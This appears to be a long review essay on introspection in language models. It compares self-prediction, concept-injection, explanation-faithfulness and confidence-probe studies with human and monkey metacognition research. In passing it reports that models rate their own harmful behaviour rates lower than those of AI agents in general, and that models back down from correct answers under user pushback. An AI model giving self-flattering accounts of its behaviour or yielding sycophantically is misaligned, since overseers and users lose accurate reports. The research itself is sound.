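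A model might also have memorised facts about itself. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 examples of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour, none of which asked the model about itself. On prompts where this training changed its answers, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on memorised facts about its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

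The researchers suggest that the models may be simulating themselves. Suppose a model is asked for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount". Its earlier layers could work out the continuation, "Fuji", just as they would for the phrase alone, and its later layers could pick out the "u". GPT-4o can't do this for Llama, because running the phrase through GPT-4o's weights produces GPT-4o's continuation.

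Self-simulation would therefore give a model an advantage over every outsider with different weights, without any mechanism for observing its own states. It would also explain why the predictions changed along with the behaviour, since a model with changed weights would simulate the changed answers. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about a long response, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Self-simulation would explain this too, because a whole story is too long to compute in advance without writing anything. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would back down when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. The mechanism is still a hypothesis, because the researchers tested only behaviour.

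*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, without any fine-tuning, models on average predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (*p* = 0.021). This is an easier test than the one in *Looking Inward*, because the other models had not been trained on the target model's answers and so had little information about its behaviour. GPT-5.2 also seemed to predict the outcome of its own longer reasoning. Its forecasts of what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. But closeness was measured by KL divergence, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, so the forecasts could have scored better simply by being more cautious.

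A model can simulate its answer to a question without learning whether that answer is right. A model that simulates its answer about Obama's birthplace gets "Chicago", perhaps with a high probability, but no sign that Chicago is wrong. Binder and colleagues point out that correctness depends on the world, which the model can't access directly, whereas the second letter of an answer depends only on the answer. The model could still use the probability of its simulated answer to state its confidence, but that statement would be about as informative as the token probability, which anyone with the weights can get by running the model once.

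*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a criterion that Song and colleagues proposed in 2025. It requires a self-report to be more reliable than any process available to a third party that takes no more computation. Self-simulation would fail this test if the third party can run the model, but could pass if they can't.

### Are a model's explanations about itself?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, approached the question through explanations. A model reads a patient's profile, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then has to predict what the first would answer for a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers measured

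gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases in medicine, business and ethics, the gain was between 11% and 37%.

Any sensible explanation might help, so the researchers replaced each one with an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful in all five model families:

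| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The advantage is consistent but small, since another model's explanation provides 88% to 95% of the benefit. In four of the families, some of the advantage could come from the model's written reasoning, which it can consult when it explains its answer. Gemma 3 doesn't write out its reasoning and had the smallest advantage, 1.7 percentage points.

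Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge, but something like self-simulation could also produce it. If a model's weights make age count heavily in its diagnoses, they will probably also lead it to mention age when it explains one. The explanation would then match the model's behaviour even if the model had no access to how it reached that answer. The comparison is also a fairly weak test of privileged access, because the other model was giving its own reasons for the same answer and hadn't seen how the target answered other cases. An outsider who had studied those answers might have written a more useful explanation.

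### Forecasts from an outsider with the same record

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, gave an outsider exactly this kind of record, though for forecasts instead of explanations. They measured how often 12 models and model versions behaved in certain ways under different conditions. One evaluation, for example, recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, for each of many academic subjects. The model then had to predict these rates. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual rates, averaged over the evaluations:

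| Information available | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, the same model asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28, an outside analyst with the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, the same model asked about AI agents in general |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.35, the average of other models' predictions about themselves |

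The analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been better at interpreting records than some of the models it was compared with. But the models predicted no better from their own record than from another model's, so the useful information seems to have been in the record. Asking a model about itself did clearly make the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

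A negative result means little if there was nothing distinctive for the model to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each behaviour was specific to the model. For accuracy in different subjects, the behaviour closest to knowing what one knows, the share was only about 4%. Other models' average accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the target model's accuracy, while the target's own predictions correlated at only 0.43, even when it was given the exact questions. So a model that knows which subjects it finds hard mostly knows which subjects all models find hard. It could still know which particular facts it has learned, but the evaluation didn't cover this.

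In some evaluations of models acting as customer-service agents, nearly all the variation was specific to the model, but self-prediction was still weak. This is better evidence against self-knowledge, although the model had to predict from only the start of each interaction.

These results are compatible with those of *Looking Inward* because they concern different kinds of fact. A model can compute a one-word answer while it reads a question about that answer. But no single computation contains the rate at which it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations, so the model would have to learn that rate from a record of its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had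 behaved before it.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

To test reports about a model's present state, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put something into that state and asked the model whether it noticed. The experiment has three steps:

1. The experimenter records the hidden state when a model reads "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "dust", and subtracts the average state for other words. The result is a vector for the concept.
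2. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its processing and will do so on some trials. It asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.
3. On injection trials, the experimenter adds the vector to the model's hidden states at one layer. On control trials nothing is added.

A trial counts as a success only if the model coherently reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that had already written about dust, for example, could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, and it never reported an injection in 100 control trials.

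Lindsey also checked whether injections just make a model more likely to agree. The same vectors did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions where the right answer was "no". The model noticed random vectors only when they were much larger, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials. Since the prompt is the same on every trial and contains no trace of the injected concept, someone reading only the prompt could not do better than chance.

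But the model may be detecting only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's design, the trials with an injection are also the only unusual ones. They added a third condition that manipulates only the prompt, not the hidden states, with text such as "You are obsessed with X". They used open models because the Claude models' hidden states are not publicly accessible.

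Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when their only options were to report an injection or nothing. They also reported injections when the researchers had changed only the prompt. When the researchers added a third option, reporting a change to the prompt, Llama was close to chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly reported no change. Gemma-3-27B also passed the test with two options and failed the one with three.

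Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect only a general sensitivity to irregularity. Correctly naming the concept doesn't rule this out, because once a model has said that it detects something, the injected vector makes the concept's name a likely next word. Still, the obsessive prompt also changes the model's internal state, and a model that noticed an overactive concept could reasonably flag both cases. The experiment therefore shows that the reports don't identify injections specifically, but not whether they reflect some other property of the internal state. Claude may or may not have the same weakness.

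In another of Lindsey's experiments, the experimenter inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it, rather than asking about injections. The model normally called the word an accident. If the experimenter had also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal states before that word, the model tended to accept the word as its own. Its answer about its intention therefore depended on an earlier internal state as well as on the text. However, a simple check of whether the word had been likely could produce the same result.

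### Accurate reports that bypass the state

Singh and colleagues also re-examined two studies that took a different approach. In these, experimenters sorted texts into groups according to the model's hidden states, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used sentences about ethical behaviour, while Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) used prompts that contradict a fact the model knows, such as one stating that the capital of France is Rome. Success was supposed to mean that the model could read its own states.

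Singh and colleagues compared the models with classifiers given only the input embeddings, the vectors for the words before any layer has processed them. In the ethics task, the classifiers matched or beat the models. In one version of the task about contradicted facts, Llama 3-70B scored 0.46 and Gemma 3-27B scored 0.48, while classifiers given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 0.50 and 0.57. These classifiers serve the same purpose as a question-only baseline, and their scores leave no evidence of privileged access in these tasks.

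They also replaced the ethics labels with arbitrary ones that still matched a direction in the hidden states but no longer matched anything in the text. The model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. This is weaker evidence, because an arbitrary direction may be harder to learn from a limited number of examples.

Training can produce the same illusion. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained Llama-3.2-1B to report how active one of its own neurons was at a given word. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but they often failed to change when the researchers replaced the neuron's activity with a different value, especially for neurons in later layers. The model had learned to estimate the activity from other signals that usually go with it, which the researchers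 call causal bypass. Training on examples with replaced values fixed most of the problem.

P(IK), the trained estimate of a model's chance of answering correctly, could likewise be accurate on ordinary questions without depending on whether the model has the particular fact. Testing this would require changing whether the model has that fact while keeping the question the same.

### Information that never reaches the report

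Conversely, a model can fail to report information that its hidden states contain. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.5007). In the two models tested most thoroughly, a linear probe on the hidden states made the same distinction with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy.

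The models' reports were also no more accurate than the judgments of an observer that had only the visible text. This observer, an unaltered copy of the same model, was the weakest of the three observers Ferrara had designed. Because the models' reports were only as accurate as chance, a stronger observer couldn't have changed the conclusion.

Qwen2.5-7B can learn to do this task. After fine-tuning, it correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones in a test with new kinds of alteration. Without fine-tuning, it always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer was lower on altered runs and separated them from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.647. The words a model chooses can therefore fail to show a signal that is present elsewhere in its output.

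The precise AUROC comes from only two of the eight models, and Ferrara tested the others on far fewer questions. None of the eight had more than about 15 billion parameters, so the result doesn't conflict with the larger Llama's success at noticing injections. It does support the general point that a probe's accuracy doesn't indicate what a model can report.

### What each comparison controls for

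The positive and negative results often differ because the self-report had to beat different things:

| Study | Comparison | What the comparison controls for | Result for the self-report | Remaining explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Another model trained on the target's answers | Habits visible in a record, general ability | Clear advantage on short answers | Self-simulation |
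| Mayne and colleagues | Another model's explanation of the same answer | The help that any sensible explanation gives | Small advantage | Habits visible in a record, or the same weights shaping both answer and explanation |
| Blandfort and Pawar | An analyst with the same record, and questions about AI in general | Habits visible in a record, behaviour common to AI models | No advantage | |
| Lindsey | Trials with no injection | Clues in the prompt, a habit of answering "yes" | Success on about 20% of trials | Sensitivity to anything unusual |
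| Singh and colleagues | Trials with a changed prompt | Sensitivity to anything unusual | Failure in the open models tested | |
| Ferrara | Unaltered runs, and an observer with only the text | A habit of answering "yes", clues in the text | No better than chance | |

None of these comparisons tests whether a model has stored a particular fact. The closest is the cross-training test by Kadavath and colleagues, where the self-prediction advantage was only about 0.013 in AUROC. Self-simulation could also produce that advantage. A model that starts working out its answer while reading the question would have some indication of how strongly it favours that answer. Its peer would have that indication only for the peer's own answer.

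Steering experiments avoid the problem of question-side information, which no baseline can do. When Gemma abstains on a question after being steered one way and answers it after being steered another, the topic, format and difficulty are the same both times, so they can't explain the change. But steering shows only what happens when confidence changes, not whether Gemma's confidence is normally higher for facts it has learned. The evidence for that still comes from correctness labels, which a detector can predict from shortcuts in the dataset.

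## How have psychologists separated self-monitoring from item difficulty?

A student who expects to remember the capital of France but not the capital of Chad may be consulting her memory, or she may just know that most people find Chad harder. Psychologists had to separate these two explanations long before researchers trained probes on language models. Their work shows what self-monitoring looks like in people and animals, and how much of it remains after accounting for what an informed outsider could predict.

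### The feeling of knowing

People who can't recall an answer often sense that they would recognise it, which psychologists call the feeling of knowing. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) tested how well this feeling predicts what a person knows in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*. Each of 168 undergraduates answered general-knowledge questions until they had missed at least 12. They then ranked the missed questions by comparing two or three at a time and choosing the one whose answer they thought they were more likely to recognise. Finally, they took a test on the same questions. Two groups had a multiple-choice test, a third saw the answers briefly and tried to recall them, and a fourth tried to identify each answer from very short flashes on a screen.

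The researchers compared the student's own ranking with two others taken from published data on how other people had done on the same questions. They reported correlations of 0.38, 0.28 and 0.12, and their formula converts each one to the share of pairs that the ranking put in the right order. This share is close to an AUROC but leaves out ties.

| Basis of the ranking | Pairs in the right order |
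|---|---|
| Share of other people who recalled the answer | 69% |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | 64% |
| Average feeling of knowing among others who missed the question | 56% |

A table of how hard each question was for other people predicted a student's results better than the student did. The difference was clear on the multiple-choice tests but absent among the students who relearned the answers. Random error in the students' judgments doesn't seem to explain it. When asked again, they repeated 83% of their choices, and they changed their minds mostly about questions that were tied or adjacent in their ranking. The table still predicted better than the students on pairs that were further apart.

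The students still knew something that the table did not contain. When two questions were similar in difficulty, the students' own feelings put them in the correct order 67% of the time, while the remaining difference in difficulty did so only 54% of the time. Plain subtraction gives the students an advantage of −0.05, so it misses this knowledge. Hewitt and colleagues identified this problem.

The students' task was also hard because the experiment used only questions they had just failed to answer. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, objects to this common practice. Experimenters leave out correct answers because they know those answers are correct, but the person answering can't be sure, so judging them is also part of self-monitoring. Probes for language models are tested on questions the model answers correctly as well as ones it gets wrong, so their scores are not directly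 comparable with the students' 64%.

### What a listener can work out

An outsider can also use a person's track record. Vesonder and Voss (1985), in *On the ability to predict one's own responses while learning*, put people in groups of three. A Learner studied 48 sentences over four rounds, each with a test, and predicted which ones they would recall. A Listener heard the Learner's answers and also predicted which sentences the Learner would recall. An Observer predicted the Learner's recall without hearing the answers.

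The Learner had almost no advantage over the Listener, and both did better than the Observer. Vesonder and Voss attributed accurate predictions to knowing which items the Learner had recalled in the previous round and estimating how hard the items were, both of which the Listener could also do.

In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing* (Jameson, Nelson and colleagues, 1993), 106 participants tried to answer general-knowledge questions and predicted which of the missed answers they would recognise. An observer who had watched these attempts predicted the participant's recognition less accurately than the participant did, but better than a judge who knew almost nothing about the participant. Both participants' and observers' predictions were related to visible behaviour, such as how long the participant took to give up and how plausible a wrong answer was.

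The two results are compatible. A Listener who has just heard someone recall a sentence has nearly the best possible clue to whether that person will recall it again. An observer who has seen only a failed attempt has much less evidence, so the person's private information can help more.

### Judging memory by what comes to mind

One explanation of the feeling of knowing, called direct access, is that the mind has a monitor that detects whether a memory is present even when the person can't retrieve it. Koriat compares this to checking a computer's list of files without opening the file. He proposes instead that people try to retrieve the answer and judge whether they know it by how much comes to mind and how easily. On this account, called the accessibility model, they have no direct way of telling whether what comes to mind is correct.

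To test this, Koriat showed 30 students strings of four letters, such as FKDR, and gave them another task for 18 seconds. The students then reported as many letters as they could remember, rated their chance of recognising the string on a scale from 0 to 100, and tried to pick it out of eight strings.

| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average rating | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
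| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

Wrong letters also raised the ratings. Among trials with the same number of correct letters, ratings were higher when the student reported more wrong ones, in 19 of 20 comparisons. Recognition was usually lower when the student reported more wrong letters. In two trials, students mistakenly recalled the previous string and got all four letters wrong, and their ratings averaged 90.

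The ratings still predicted recognition well because 88.8% of the letters students reported were correct. Someone who can't tell right memories from wrong ones can still monitor their memory well if most of what comes to mind is right. This kind of monitoring fails on questions that readily bring a wrong answer to mind. In an earlier study that Koriat describes, people matched words with translations in unfamiliar languages. For words that most people matched with the wrong translation, higher confidence went with more errors.

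Cheang and colleagues found something similar in Llama, whose hidden states reflected recall much better than truth. If Koriat is right, people asked about Obama's birthplace could make the same mistake for a similar reason.

### From shared cues to private ones

In *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, Koriat (1997) extended the idea to predictions people make while learning. Some of the cues they use come from the material, such as how closely two words are related. Others come from the conditions of study, such as how often a pair has appeared. A third group, which Koriat calls mnemonic cues, consists of internal signs, such as how easily an answer comes to mind or a memory of having got it right last time.

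In one experiment, students studied the same list of word pairs twice. Their recall rose by 30 percentage points between the two rounds, but the recall they predicted rose by only 16. However, they slightly overestimated the effect of difficulty, predicting a gap of 35 points between easy and hard pairs when the actual gap was 29. If students had based their predictions directly on the strength of each memory, repetition and difficulty should have affected their predictions about as much as their recall.

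A second experiment compared people with each other. Twenty-four students studied 70 pairs of Hebrew words over four rounds. After each pair, they estimated their chance of recalling the second word when shown the first. Koriat then replaced each student's predictions with those of another randomly chosen student, much as a peer-model baseline replaces one model's states with another's. Converting his correlations as before gives these shares of correctly ordered pairs:

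| Round | Own predictions | Another student's predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 83.0% | 81.5% | 1.5 points |
| Fourth | 94.5% | 79.0% | 15.5 points |

In the first round, a student's predictions were hardly better than a stranger's. They mostly depended on how closely the two words were related, which anyone could see. By the fourth round, they depended less on this relationship, agreed less with other students' predictions, and were much more accurate for the student who made them.

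Koriat suggests that the students had begun to use privileged knowledge of their own learning. However, their predictions in later rounds matched their results on the previous test even more closely than their results on the next test. A Listener like the one in Vesonder and Voss's experiment would have heard the previous results and could have used them too, but the other student in Koriat's comparison did not have them.

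Nelson and colleagues distinguish two senses of privileged access. In the weaker sense, a person has information that others lack but could have had if they had been there. In the stronger sense, nobody else could have the information, as with how a pain feels. Nelson and colleagues use the term only in the weaker sense, and experiments like these can show privileged access only in that sense. The apparent size of the person's advantage depends on what the outsider has been allowed to see.

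### Monkeys that decline a test

Animals can't say how confident they are, so experimenters give them a way to avoid a test. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (Hampton, 2001), a monkey saw a picture, and after a delay the test was to pick it out from others. On some trials, before the test pictures appeared, the monkey could choose to take the test and get a favourite food if it was right, or decline and get a less attractive food for certain. On other trials it had to take the test.

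The monkeys were more accurate when they chose to take the test than when they had to take it, so they tended to decline when their memory was poor. They also declined more often after longer delays, and overwhelmingly when the experimenter had shown no picture at the start.

Declining hard tests is not enough to show that an animal monitors its memory. Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), separates public cues, which an onlooker could use equally well, from private ones, which only the animal has. His first example is a dolphin that had to tell a tone of 2,100 hertz from lower tones and could decline a trial by pressing a third paddle. It mostly did so when the tone was just below 2,100 hertz, where the task was hardest. But it could have learned that tones in that range seldom led to a reward, without any sense of being unsure. Hampton lists four possible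 explanations for such behaviour:

| Explanation | Why the animal declines | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the task | Similar trials have often gone unrewarded | Change the stimuli and see whether the behaviour carries over at once |
| The animal's own behaviour | It has learned that hesitation tends to precede failure | Offer the choice before the test appears |
| Competing responses | No answer attracts it strongly, so the decline option wins | Offer the choice before or after the test, not during it |
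| Introspection | It detects that its memory is weak or absent | Rule out the other explanations |

All four have counterparts in language models. A topic that a model usually gets wrong is like the dolphin's range of tones. The time a model takes to state its answer, which seemed to explain the probe's success on Ouro-RLTT's logic puzzles, is like an animal's hesitation. Competing responses are a serious problem for the abstention experiments of Kumaran and colleagues. The option to abstain appeared alongside the possible answers, so a model could abstain just because no answer was attractive enough. Experimenters could reduce this problem by having the model accept or decline each question before the options appear.

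Hampton's monkeys chose whether to take the test before they saw it, so competing responses are unlikely to explain their choices, and hesitation over the test pictures can't. The trials with no picture to remember are the most interesting comparison for research on language models, because they remove the memory without changing the choice the animal faces. An onlooker could also have seen that no picture appeared, so these trials don't prove that the cue was private. But the monkeys had not been trained to decline on them, and on ordinary trials with equal delays an onlooker would have had little basis for judging whether the monkey remembered. Hampton tentatively favours introspection as the explanation.

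The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that the results of experiments like these have a simpler explanation, which he calls first-order because it requires the animal to think only about the world and not about its own mind. Beliefs and desires vary in strength, so a monkey that only faintly remembers the picture only weakly expects to win the better food, and the guaranteed food attracts it more. To explain why animals sometimes hold back or look for more information, Carruthers added a mechanism that delays action when two plans are almost equally strong. Critics have replied that a mechanism that evaluates the animal's other processes is already a form of metacognition.

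Under Carruthers' explanation, the cue is still private, because an onlooker can't see how faint the monkey's memory is. An animal can therefore use a private cue without a second-order representation, that is, a thought about its own memory. Likewise, evidence that a language model's abstentions depend on its internal confidence doesn't by itself show that the model has second-order representations.

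Later experiments made the simplest learned-cue explanations less plausible for monkeys. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2011) tested whether monkeys would keep declining trials appropriately when the task changed, to answer the objection that they had merely learned which trials were hard. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* concludes that rhesus monkeys can accurately monitor some of their memories, and according to Hampton (2019), some of this monitoring appears to rest on introspection.

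### Type-2 sensitivity and meta-d′

Psychologists call the original task type 1 and the judgment of one's own answer type 2. Type-2 sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The AUROC of a model's confidence is one way to measure it. Type-2 sensitivity differs from calibration, which is whether stated confidence matches accuracy. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who states 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person has perfect type-2 sensitivity but terrible calibration.

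Type-2 sensitivity depends on how good someone is at the task itself. Suppose an observer has to say which of two signals appeared, and each signal produces evidence that follows a bell curve around its own average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). An unbiased observer is right 69% of the time when d′ is 1 and 84% of the time when it is 2. If the observer's confidence uses all the available evidence, the AUROC of that confidence is about 0.66 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. The score is higher when the task is easier, even though self-monitoring is perfect in both cases.

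Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the experimenter recorded. Dividing it by the real d′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, meaning that the confidence ratings reflect only part of the available evidence. Servajean and Servajean measured the M-ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence was missing the word "the". Every M-ratio was between 0.5 and 1. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of the other models, but its lead in M-ratio was too small to show clearly that it was better at judging its own answers.

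The M-ratio doesn't correct for item difficulty. The standard calculation treats all trials as equally hard. In 2019, the psychologists Dobromir Rahnev and Stephen Fleming showed that mixing easy and hard trials in perception experiments can inflate the result. Someone who is confident about every bright signal and unsure about every faint one can get a good type-2 score from brightness alone, just as a detector could get one from the subject alone in the science-and-history example. Researchers can keep brightness constant in a perception experiment, but nobody has a comparable control for trivia questions.

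The M-ratio is unsuitable for open-ended questions. It compares confidence ratings with the d′ of a choice between two alternatives, and a model that writes a free answer makes no such choice. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, originally reported M-ratios for language models answering trivia but later withdrew them. Cacioli had used right and wrong answers as the two alternatives, and so had calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of correctness and confidence. Their ratio was bound to be close to 1, and the differences between models reflected the shape of their confidence distributions rather than how well they monitored themselves.

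The replacement measures how much of the uncertainty about correctness disappears once the confidence is known:

normalised information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

I is Shannon's mutual information, and H is the uncertainty about correctness before the confidence is known. The measure is 0 if confidence gives no information about correctness and 1 if it shows exactly which answers are wrong. It doesn't require the task to be a two-way choice. On TriviaQA, it ranged from 0.151 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.300 for the base version of Llama-3-8B. Confidence was the average log-probability of the words in each answer, so this tested error detection after the model had answered.

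In an earlier version of the results, the least accurate model had the most informative confidence and the most accurate model had the least informative. This pattern was largely due to scoring errors. The automatic scorer missed 53% of one model's correct answers because it often failed to find a right answer inside a longer sentence. With corrected labels, the relationship weakened on TriviaQA and disappeared on a second dataset, Natural Questions.

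The new measure accounts for how often a model is right, but not for which questions are easy. In the science-and-history example, confidence that depended only on the subject would score 0.28, higher than three of Cacioli's four models. On this sample, the measure also ranks the models in the same order as AUROC. It avoids the M-ratio's faults, but only a baseline or a set of equally difficult questions can show whether confidence reflects anything beyond the question.

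### Would people pass?

The students in Nelson and colleagues' experiment would fail if judged by the subtraction that Seo and colleagues use, and Koriat's students would barely pass after studying a list once. If Koriat is right, people would completely fail an even harder test that accepted only direct access to memory, with no use of cues.

Someone who notices that two words are related is judging the words, not monitoring their own memory. This is a good reason for strict tests to subtract what an outsider can infer from the question. But the number of letters that come to mind and the ease with which an answer arrives are cues from the person's own attempt to remember, even though they can mislead. Llama's one-word confidence is a similar kind of cue, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss it as a mere cue while accepting the human version as self-knowledge.

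The human results also help in judging whether an advantage is small. A language model that meets each question in a new conversation has no memory of earlier tests, which seems to have been the cue that helped Koriat's students most. The first round is therefore the closer comparison. Its advantage of 0.015 is about the size of the self-prediction advantages that Kadavath and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues found between models. The tasks are too different for this match to mean much by itself, but models trained on much of the same text are in some ways like students who have studied the same list, and a stranger's predictions worked almost as well for those students as their own.

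Students with different backgrounds had a larger advantage. Their own feelings beat other people's average feelings by 0.08 on general-knowledge questions, and beat the difficulty table by 0.13 on questions of similar difficulty. Similarly, a test of language models would be most likely to find self-knowledge if it used peers trained on different text and questions that are equally hard for those peers.

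## What counts as a model-side state?

Koriat's students judged their memories by what came to mind, which is self-knowledge under some definitions and only a useful cue under others. The same problem arises with language models. Two researchers can agree on every AUROC and still disagree about whether a hidden state contains information about the model, because there are at least five accounts of what that would mean.

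### What the question leaves over

Seo and colleagues treat anything that helps predict correctness as model-side unless it is question-side information. *Masked by Consensus* follows the same idea in separating public and private parts.

The best argument for this view is a comparison with people. A student needs only reading comprehension to recognise that a question is about history, and nobody would call that self-awareness. A self-aware student who is weak in history would also notice exceptions, such as a history question she can answer. The view is also easy to apply, because it requires two detectors and a subtraction but no theory of mental states.

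Its main difficulty is that some facts concern a question and a model together. A suitcase has a weight, but whether it is too heavy depends on who is lifting it. Difficulty can work the same way, as these invented success rates show:

| | Science | History | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model B | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | |

The two subjects are equally hard overall and the two models equally good, but the subject alone predicts each model's errors well. Statisticians call this an interaction. Seo and colleagues treat it as question-side because anyone can see the subject, but model A's difficulty with history is surely a fact about the model.

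One fix is to count a question's average difficulty across many models as question-side, and a model's deviations from that average as model-side. The whole pattern in the table would then be model-side. But the average depends on which models are included. Suppose no current model can name the mayor of a small town in 1950, because the only record is in a local newspaper's archive. The question is hard for every model, so its difficulty counts as question-side. If someone trains several new models on the archive, the average changes, and the older models' failure becomes partly model-side although nothing inside them has changed. This dependence on other models is acceptable in a measure of how models differ, but odd in a definition of what one model is aware of.

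The leftover information may also have nothing to do with knowledge. Tokenizers split rare names into more tokens than common ones, and the splits differ between models. A probe could learn that the model tends to fail on names split into many tokens. This clue is specific to the model and could survive the subtraction, but it reflects how the tokenizer split the name rather than what the model has stored.

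### An advantage over outsiders

Another approach compares the system with an outsider. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a process as introspection if it tells a system about its own internal states more reliably than an outsider could find out with the same amount of computation or less. The outsider must have no special knowledge of the situation.

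Song and colleagues support the definition with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he then says that he has a fever, he is right, and the fever helped to cause his statement, but he hasn't introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer. They also argue that if an outsider could get the same information with the same effort, asking the model is no better than using an outside evaluator.

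They applied the definition to sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence, and the subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a further test, the models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models given the same prompt and sentence.

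The results for crazy and factual sentences are good evidence that the models were judging the text. The comparison with other models is weaker evidence, because neither the models nor the outsiders beat chance, so there was no ability to compare. Temperature is also an awkward test of access to internal states because, as *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out, it takes effect only after the model has computed its probabilities. A model could detect it from the inside only by comparing the words it predicted with the words that appeared.

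For knowledge of facts, the implied test is close to the peer-model baseline. It checks whether the model predicts its own errors better than an outsider who uses no more computation. The model may rely entirely on the question, provided that the outsider can't predict the errors as well from it. If model A predicts that it will fail at history, it has privileged access compared with an outsider who has never seen its results, but not compared with one who has.

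The verdict therefore depends on what the outsider may use, and researchers set different limits. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) allows the outsider only the model's input and output text. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* compares the model with a second model that sees the first model's inputs and outputs and has equal resources for training and computation.

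In an experiment that Singh and colleagues discuss, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each with randomly chosen preferences that the training data never stated. One person might care a lot about a flat's size and little about its age. When they asked the model how much weight it gave each feature, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its actual choices. An outsider who saw only one conversation could not have known these weights, but someone who could ask the model to make many choices could have calculated them, as the experimenters did.

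The hardest case for this account is an outsider who runs a copy of the model, since the copy can repeat any process that the model applies to itself. Slower hardware makes no difference, because Song and colleagues count only the computation, not the time or resources needed to run it. If this outsider were allowed, no model would have privileged access to anything, and neither would a person whose brain someone had copied perfectly. The rule that the outsider can have no special knowledge must therefore exclude having a copy. But then a closed model could lose its privileged access when its developer published it, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

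Song and colleagues accept that their definition doesn't fit every intuition about extreme cases. For example, they suggest excluding a shortcut that gives a model the value of one neuron, since that state seems too low-level. Their definition is meant to capture what is useful about introspection in AI, and for that purpose the answer may reasonably depend on who is asking.

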